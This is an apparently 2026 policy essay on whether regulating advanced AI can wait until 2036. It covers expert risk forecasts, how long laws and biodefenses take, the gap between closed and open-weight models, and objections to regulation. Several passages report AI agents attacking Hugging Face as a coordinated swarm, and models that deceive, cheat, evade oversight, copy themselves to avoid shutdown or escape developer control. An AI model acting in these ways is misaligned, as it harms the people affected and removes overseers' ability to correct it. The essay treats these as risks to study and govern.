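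LEAP also asked panelists about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. They answered once for a scenario of slow progress by 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and once for LEAP's rapid scenario.

| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
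| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute published no figure for 2036. Linear interpolation between its 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 0.4% in the slow scenario and 2.2% in the rapid one.

The panelists put the risk by 2050 five times as high with rapid progress, but slowing AI would not necessarily cut it by four-fifths, because the two scenarios may differ in many ways besides speed. If very advanced AI exists by 2030, companies probably raced each other and governments probably did little to restrain them, and those conditions could be dangerous at any speed. Faster progress probably does cause some of the difference, since both optimists and pessimists wrote that it leaves society less time to adapt, but the survey cannot show how much. The same caution applies to the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the biorisk forecast.

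These estimates also reflect what forecasters expect governments to do. Some gave a low chance of mass death because they thought smaller disasters would first prompt governments to require protection. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. A low forecast that assumes governments will step in is poor evidence that it would be safe for them not to.

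### Why estimates of extinction differ so much

The most careful attempt to explain why people disagree about the risk of extinction from AI took place in the spring of 2023. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* (human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers) by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

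The choice of participants explains some of the gap. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. That community has long treated AI as a major threat, so the specialists' median does not represent AI researchers in general. The superforecasters had better records on ordinary questions, but those questions usually resolve within a few years and offer little practice at judging unprecedented events decades away.

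Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The skeptics also thought that AI systems were less likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction, that killing every human would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger.

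These differences came from different starting points. Skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI.

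The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The incidents of 2026 are partly evidence of this kind, although they did not show agents resisting a shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

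AI could raise the risk of human extinction through biology even if it has no goals of its own. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that ordinary scientific progress could teach us how within a century. If AI compresses that century into ten years, someone could know how by 2036, even if every AI model refuses to help with weapons. Commenters replied that AI would also speed up work on defenses, and that developers could direct it toward detecting outbreaks. The 2036 date depends on the most aggressive forecasts of scientific progress, and an attack would take much more than knowledge. But faster science would also leave less time to build the defenses.

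None of the 2023 figures is a ten-year forecast. If the risk were spread evenly over the rest of the century, the worried group's 20% would come to about 3% per decade and the skeptics' 0.12% to about 0.016%, or one in 6,000. An even spread probably understates the risk the worried group saw in the coming decades, since they expected AI to be in charge by 2045. Many of the skeptics still considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

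## How long laws and other protections take

Experts in the 2025 biorisk survey thought safeguards could remove most of the danger AI adds. Safeguards only help once they are working, so whether a government can safely wait until 2036 to start depends partly on how long it takes to turn a proposal into a working protection. Recent laws and the response to COVID-19 give some examples of how long this takes.

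### From proposal to enforcement

The European Union, California and New York have tried to write binding rules for advanced AI. The last column of the table shows the number of months from each rule's first proposal to the day a regulator could penalize a company for breaking it.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duties | Enforcement | Lead time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 | 51 |
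| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | August 2028 | 87 |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | vetoed September 2024 | none | none | none |
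| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 |

The EU's high-risk rules cover AI used for decisions such as hiring, and more than half of their lead time comes after adoption. This summer the EU passed its first amendments to the AI Act, which postponed the high-risk duties. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), six days before most of those duties were due to start. Politicians had agreed on the law's aims two years earlier, but officials needed more time to finish the technical standards that companies need to comply (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*).

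The 63-month figure for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, overstates how slow Europe was, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them. The European Parliament added some to its version in June 2023, and enforcement came 38 months after that. The 38-month figure is the fairer one to compare with the American state laws, which deal with the same models.

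California's 12 months, by contrast, understate how long the state took, because they leave out an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Counting from SB 1047, California took 23 months to bring any frontier safety duties into force. SB 53 also requires less than SB 1047 would have. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it sets no standard that a model must meet before release.

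New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating changes, and its requirements take effect on 1 January 2027.

These lead times are probably shorter than a typical AI bill would need, because all of these bills at least passed the legislature, and most bills never do. A duty to publish a safety plan is also only a first step toward protection, because legislators have to start again if the plans turn out to be poor.

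### Federal law since July 2025

After the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium, Republican leaders tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill, but dropped the idea in early December 2025. On 11 December President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the outcome depended on courts and Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week.

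The next attempt also included federal rules. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states could still regulate how people use AI. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

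The draft's three-year limit on state laws was shorter and narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but it focused much more directly on catastrophic risk. It would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties that state attorneys general could enforce. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum, because states could not add to them if a new danger appeared during the three years.

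Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards. Congress had not passed any law restricting frontier AI by the November elections.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027. Their win upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and that other Democrats want to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory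 rules, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, which would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. On Hashim's early count, Democrats could have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, but overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The forecast therefore depends mainly on Trump changing his mind, and Hashim admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

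Even if Hashim is right, the duties would start some months after the law was signed. SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, and the RAISE Act will have taken about a year. With similar delays, a federal law signed in March 2027 would take effect between June 2027 and March 2028.

### What a government can do within days

Executive action was much faster. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that promises not to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". It calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it states that it is not intended to create a license.

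Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of concerns about their safeguards against hacking. The controls were aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The department later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. Without an AI safety law, the government had caused a leading model to be withdrawn worldwide and allowed it back within 19 days.

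If officials can withdraw a dangerous model in an afternoon, they may not need a statute that takes years. This is a serious objection to the claim that only early legislation can protect anyone.

But nobody could have predicted the decision from published rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary, because there had been no formal testing and there was no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the export rules fit the case poorly, and that in May 2025 the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

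On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The think tank, which opposes Trump on most things, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president with no published criteria could favor a friendly company or punish a critic. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two sources reflect one opinion. Some people in the industry seem to share his discomfort. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to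 Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found people there who missed Biden-style regulation.

Emergency powers can also do less than the June episode suggests. Commerce could end public access to Fable 5 because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled. The same order would do nothing about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, and little about one that a foreign company offered from abroad. It also might not stop the developer from using the model internally, where loss of control may be most likely to begin.

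### Defenses against a biological attack

A government can get two kinds of warning about biological attacks. One is evidence that AI can help people make a weapon, which might come months or years before anyone tries. The other is an outbreak. After the first kind, a government could still build many protections that would be useless if it started them after an outbreak.

Screening of DNA orders is probably the quickest protection to expand, because the methods exist and many large sellers already use them. The US government first published guidance on checking customers and orders in 2010, but left it voluntary. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 led to a rule that researchers with federal money, but not other buyers, must buy from sellers that screen. The rule was due to take effect in late April 2025, 18 months after the order. In early May, within two weeks of that date, President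 Trump ordered officials to replace the rule within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

A government could tighten screening of DNA orders after a warning about AI's abilities if the warning came a year or two before the danger. It could not recall DNA that customers had already received. After an outbreak, tighter screening might stop a second attacker but would come too late to stop the first.

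An early detection network has to be running before an outbreak starts, because one built afterward can track the spread but can't provide weeks of advance notice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began a national program to test sewage for the COVID-19 virus in September 2020, and by February 2022 it covered more than 400 sites. Reaching that many sites in 17 months is encouraging, but scientists already knew the virus's genetic sequence. Finding an engineered agent that nobody has described means sequencing much of the genetic material in each sample and spotting what does not belong, which costs more and produces more false alarms.

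The success of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 depended heavily on earlier work. Scientists in China published the sequence of the virus in January. A volunteer in the United States received a trial dose nine weeks later, and US regulators authorized a vaccine in December, 11 months after the sequence was published. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated by late May 2021, more than 16 months after publication. Designing the vaccine took only days because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and mRNA, the genetic material that the first vaccines used to carry instructions to human cells.

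The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time from sequence to vaccine to 100 days. An outbreak that doubles every ten days grows about a thousandfold in that time, so people would still need masks, clean indoor air and enough hospital staff to get through the first three months. AI may shorten the design stage further, but design was already the shortest part. A government can design a vaccine after an outbreak starts, but by then it is too late to build the factories, test the general method or train the staff in time for the first wave.

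Governments can also reverse progress on these protections. In August 2025 the US health department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Stocks of protective equipment are easier to restore, since a government can buy masks within months if there is no pandemic, but this was much harder in the spring of 2020, when countries around the world tried to buy them at once.

### The adaptation buffer

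A new AI capability usually appears first in a model that one company controls, and open-weight models catch up later. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*. In that period, a government knows what attackers will soon be able to use. Toner suggests spending the time on defenses such as DNA screening, disease monitoring, protective equipment and broad-spectrum medicines.

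The idea follows from the fact that training the very best model gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The ability to help a novice make a virus is a fixed level, so keeping it away from attackers forever would require controls on more and more ordinary computers. Toner thinks this would fail and would take away people's freedom. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm from a capability once it has spread, alongside attempts to limit the spread.

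The buffer was short in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares release dates using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first public model to match its score on the index, so attackers had to wait 64 days for open weights with that level of ability. Raschka's other figure, 93 days, is less useful for judging the buffer because it also counts the 29 days between Kimi's release and 3 December.

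Other measures give a longer gap. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's task-length data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate. A fair range for the buffer is therefore two to ten months.

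These figures all measure general ability, and biology could differ. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which would lengthen the buffer for biological weapons without changing these scores. Companies may also reach a given level privately before the public release, which is when Raschka starts counting. A government with early access to their models would then have somewhat more time, up to 30 days under the June framework.

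Whatever its exact length, the lag between closed and open-weight models is shorter than almost every lead time above. OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists on SecureBio's written test by April 2025. At a lag of ten months, open-weight models would have had similar knowledge by February 2026, when SB 53 had been in effect for a month and the RAISE Act was almost a year from taking effect. If a legislature first proposes a law when a capability appears, open-weight models will normally have that capability before the law takes effect.

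Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is for developers to temporarily delay open releases of new capabilities. American rules alone would achieve little at present, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The second way is to forecast capabilities better, because Toner's buffer begins once there is a clear forecast, which can come before any model has the capability. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Active Site's trial that summer suggests that this warning may have been premature, but defenses that take a long time to put in place need early warning.

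Toner does not extend the argument to loss of control. A system could escape its developer's control before anyone publishes its weights, so the protection must be in place when the most advanced model first becomes capable of escaping. The only buffer against that danger is whatever advance warning a good forecast can provide.

### What a start in 2036 would miss

The next table compares starting now with starting in December 2036. Its four danger dates come from forecasts of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect it roughly at the end of 2028. The LEAP experts give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, if it comes this century. The 2035 date is the 2039 date adjusted for faster progress. Serious danger could come earlier or later than AGI, so the table's dates are examples of early, middle and late dates rather than predictions.

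| Protection and its lead time | Ready if begun now | Ready if begun in 2036 | Danger at end of 2028 | End of 2035 | End of 2039 | End of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law like SB 53, 12 months | December 2027 | December 2037 | only if begun now | only if begun now | either | either |
| DNA screening for publicly funded buyers, 18 months | June 2028 | June 2038 | only if begun now | only if begun now | either | either |
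| State law like the RAISE Act, 22 months | October 2028 | October 2038 | only if begun now | only if begun now | either | either |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 38 months | February 2030 | February 2040 | neither | only if begun now | only if begun now | either |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, 79 months | July 2033 | July 2043 | neither | only if begun now | only if begun now | either |

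If the danger arrives at the end of 2028, only the quick measures would be ready in time, even if work started now. If it arrives in 2035, all five measures would be ready if started now, but a start in 2036 would be too late. If it arrives in 2039, a modest law begun in 2036 would be ready, but anything that needs detailed technical standards would not. If it arrives in 2050, all five would be ready even with a start in 2036.

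The EU's rules for general-purpose models miss the 2039 date by only two months. For biological misuse that relies on open-weight models, even a short adaptation buffer could make up those two months.

Laws and other protections may take less time to put in place in 2036 than they have in the past. Legislatures can move much faster after a shock, as when Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 2001. By 2036 a government could also copy other countries' laws, and AI might help write the kind of standards that delayed Europe. A government could prepare to act quickly by drafting an emergency law in advance and agreeing on what would trigger it. But it would have to do that before 2036, and also train the people who would judge whether the trigger had been met.

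## Reasons to wait before regulating, and the replies

A government that starts work in 2036 will have little protection if the danger comes sooner. That matters only if the protections work and do more good than harm, and many people who want to wait doubt one or the other. Few of them oppose all rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favors light rules that address the main concerns. Some arguments for waiting are against acting before the evidence improves, while others are against a particular bill, which its sponsors could rewrite.

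### Rules that miss the real danger

One of the best arguments for having waited comes from Amodei, who now wants binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he argues that a law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic already thought then that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or do serious harm on its own, but nobody knew what form the danger would take, how to test for it or what would reduce it.

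Anthropic had run into this problem with its own safety policy. Amodei wrote that when a company sets fixed requirements for future models, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. The 95% is probably a figure of speech. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but a legislature usually takes longer to change a law.

Europe's experience supports him, since the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. His own proposals also went out of date quickly. In June he wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of a dangerous model. A month later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. They were running mainly on a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. By November he also wanted the government to be able to stop a training run.

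These examples are good reasons to avoid detailed rules about dangers nobody has seen yet, but weaker reasons to avoid requiring companies to disclose what they find. A duty to publish safety procedures and report serious incidents is useful whichever danger comes first, which is why Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. But disclosure cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so it is enough only while the danger is remote. Some stricter duties also remain useful over time. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, which looks at least as useful now as it did in 2024.

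### The Collingridge dilemma

This argument is an example of the *Collingridge dilemma*, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can fairly easily change how it develops but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

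Both sides can use the dilemma. People who want to wait emphasize how little anyone knows early on, and people who want to act emphasize how hard it is to change things later. Amodei called for binding laws in an essay where he also used the dilemma to explain why he had been cautious about early laws.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) give an example of acting too late. The United States never passed laws suited to the markets in personal data, cloud computing, search and app stores. A few companies came to dominate those markets, and AI developers now depend on them for data, computing power and customers. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare this to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change to the software harder.

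The dilemma does not show which mistake is worse in a given case, because that depends on how quickly knowledge grows and control shrinks. With AI, both are happening fast. In 2023 nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack, and by August 2026 investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from such agents to study. But the open-weight models that companies released in the meantime cannot be recalled.

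A sensible response is to start with measures that produce information or are easy to undo, such as incident reporting, and to demand stronger evidence for measures that are hard to reverse. A ten-year ban on state laws does badly by this standard because it removes state control for the whole period and does nothing to improve what legislators know by the end.

### What regulators know

Amodei also mentions an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. The information gap is especially wide in AI because the strongest models, and most of the people who understand them, are inside companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic job advertisements offering around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects that an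 outside evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply to work there.

Waiting will not close this gap. Regulators learn about AI models by testing them and investigating what goes wrong, which takes staff, money and a legal right of access. If they go ten years without these, they will probably know even less about the models of 2036 than about today's. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. Amodei would also accept private testing organizations that the government licenses and inspects. These organizations could pay better than a government agency, but they would have a reason to be lenient if AI companies chose and paid them.

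The shortage of expertise is a reason to hire experts before writing detailed technical standards. It is also a reason not to give a new agency broad powers before it has staff who can use them well.

### State laws and small companies

A law that costs every company the same amount is hardest on small ones. Suppose complying with different state AI laws costs $1 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a startup with sales of $10 million, but 0.002% for a company with sales of $50 billion. The startup may also not have a lawyer to work out which laws apply.

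Having fifty different state laws is a serious problem, but Congress can deal with it by replacing them with one national law, so this complaint supports prompt national legislation more than waiting. In 2025 Amodei wanted a national transparency standard that would supersede state laws, but by November 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, he wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That protects the public if Congress passes a weak law, but small companies would still have to keep track of the laws in fifty states.

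Exempting small companies from the most demanding duties would help them more. The Obernolte and Trahan draft did this with a revenue threshold. Such an exemption would not help with state laws on hiring or deepfakes, which also cover businesses that only use AI.

### Rules that favor the largest companies

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, makes the same argument about national rules. He accuses Amodei of *regulatory capture*, which usually means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. He wrote in a post that Amodei's plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, specialized models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

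His most specific complaint is about a bill that Anthropic wrote, which was circulating in Congress in October. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The leading models use about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If cost rises in proportion to computation, a training run costing about a hundredth as much as a leading one could cross the threshold. Yet Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Congress could meet this objection, which concerns whom the law covers, by raising the threshold.

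Raising the threshold has a drawback, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training methods improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations in a little over four years will be as capable as one trained with 10^27 today, because 3^4.2 is about 100. A threshold set at today's frontier would then miss models as capable as today's best. VandeHei and Allen report a similar reply from safety advocates, who worry about small models that people can download and modify.

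No fixed number of operations can both exempt startups and cover dangerous models for ten years. Legislators could let an agency adjust the number, or require a cheap initial test and apply the expensive duties only to models that show dangerous abilities. Sacks has found a real flaw in the bill, but fixing it does not require a long wait.

### The race with China

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown is that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned about China when he opposed a moratorium in September, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). If advanced AI brings decisive military power, rules that slow only American companies could give that power to a government that faces fewer limits on using it.

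Amodei accepts much of this. In June, he wrote that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants tighter chip export controls partly to preserve the American lead, which would leave more time for safety work.

The argument's strength depends on how much a rule slows development. Publishing test results takes almost no time from research. A legal waiting period, which Amodei suggested in November, would slow research more. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, but they could keep working with older models in the meantime, so they would lose much less than 90 days of progress. If the new model makes research 20% faster, 90 days of work with the old model would take 75 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait would delay research by 15 days.

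Four such waits would add up to 60 days. Recent estimates of how far the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, trails the best American model range from roughly that long to ten months. A single short wait would therefore probably not end the United States' lead, but a series of them might if China did nothing similar and the shortest estimate is right.

China is also acting on AI safety. Garekar notes that it has its own AI governance, and in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Even a secure American lead would not stop an American model from escaping its developer's control. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Trump said winning would help address AI's risks but also acknowledged a need for some regulation.

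### Lost and delayed benefits

Slowing AI could do great harm by delaying new medical treatments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If AI-designed medicine would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, each year of delay in its arrival would mean about six million more deaths. One in ten is only an illustration, but a much smaller share would still be a strong reason not to slow AI without good cause.

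Rules can also obstruct medical work without slowing AI in general, as Anthropic's first safeguards for Claude Fable 5 did. Strict rules on biology should therefore include a quick way to correct them.

Part of the reply is that discovery is not the slowest step in getting a drug to patients. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Slower AI would still do harm, because a drug discovered three months later reaches patients three months later. But a reform that cut one year from testing would make up for four such delays.

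He therefore wants stricter rules for AI and faster approval for the medicines it helps create. Regulators could decide now what evidence they would need to accept computer predictions of a drug's toxicity, or to let past data replace some of the patients in a trial's comparison group. They could then adopt these methods as soon as the methods worked. Accepting them too early could let unsafe drugs reach patients.

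Leaving AI unregulated doesn't guarantee that people can use it. A published standard might have let Anthropic fix the problem with Fable 5 before release, and the public might then have kept access to the model in June.

### How Amodei's position changed in 2026

In his three policy essays of 2026, Amodei went from favoring waiting to opposing it without changing his underlying argument. By June he thought the time for binding rules had come, mainly because the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI now mattered for national security. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine the most powerful AI models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could keep unsafe ones off the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described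 his ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Still, Amodei did not want to "get ahead of ourselves" by treating AI like nuclear material.

In September Amodei went further and argued for slowing AI itself. He had thought this made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the dangers of those weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them how such behavior arises. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

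This is a good account of why safety research on AI models is more productive now, but it leaves out other uses for the time. Governments could have spent an extra year after 2023 screening DNA orders, training staff and expanding disease monitoring, none of which requires studying advanced models. The September essay itself mentions that society needs time to debate how people should use AI, and that was also true in 2023.

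He decided that slowing down had become urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted group. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he gave no probability. Taken literally, that period runs from March to September 2027, and even a federal law signed in March might not take effect until after September.

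That may explain why he began with a step that companies could take at once, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then coordinate with each other, and after that try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Parekh's summary, companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do inside banks. In addition to the waiting period, the government could block any model, even during training, if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

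Amodei wants binding rules now and a slower pace, but not a halt. He called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Parekh thinks the combined powers come close to a license to train. That is a lot of power for a government that withdrew a leading model in June without published criteria, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to limit it.

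### Who should decide

Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei's motives but want opposite things. Garekar reports that in September Sacks told companies they could slow down if their own models frightened them, but should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He added that they already had a selfish reason to be careful, because a cyberattack enabled by their products could expose them to huge lawsuits. He also thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

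Lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to predict what will go wrong, but they work poorly for the largest disasters because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Companies that slow down alone also risk falling behind. Amodei recommended a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, so voluntary caution has some value. But if a company that believes in longer waits won't adopt one alone, less worried companies are even less likely to.

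Karpf, who has spent years criticizing essays by technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, noting that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. More importantly, Karpf argues that the industry should not design its own supervision. Bank supervisors matter because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators inside AI companies without that power would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic except what the company allows.

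The November essay partly answers Karpf's September argument. Its proposal would give the evaluators a legal basis and let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. It would be odd for a company to request this if it only wanted an advantage. The proposal does not resolve Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired by the companies they inspect. Other critics also want regulation without industry control. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) rejects both Trump's view that no regulation is needed and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

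If Amodei's motives are suspect, Congress should get its advice from elsewhere and check who gains from each clause. It doesn't follow that the danger is imaginary or that no rule could reduce it. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more under existing law to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Doing so would not depend on Amodei's good faith.

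### Which objections survive

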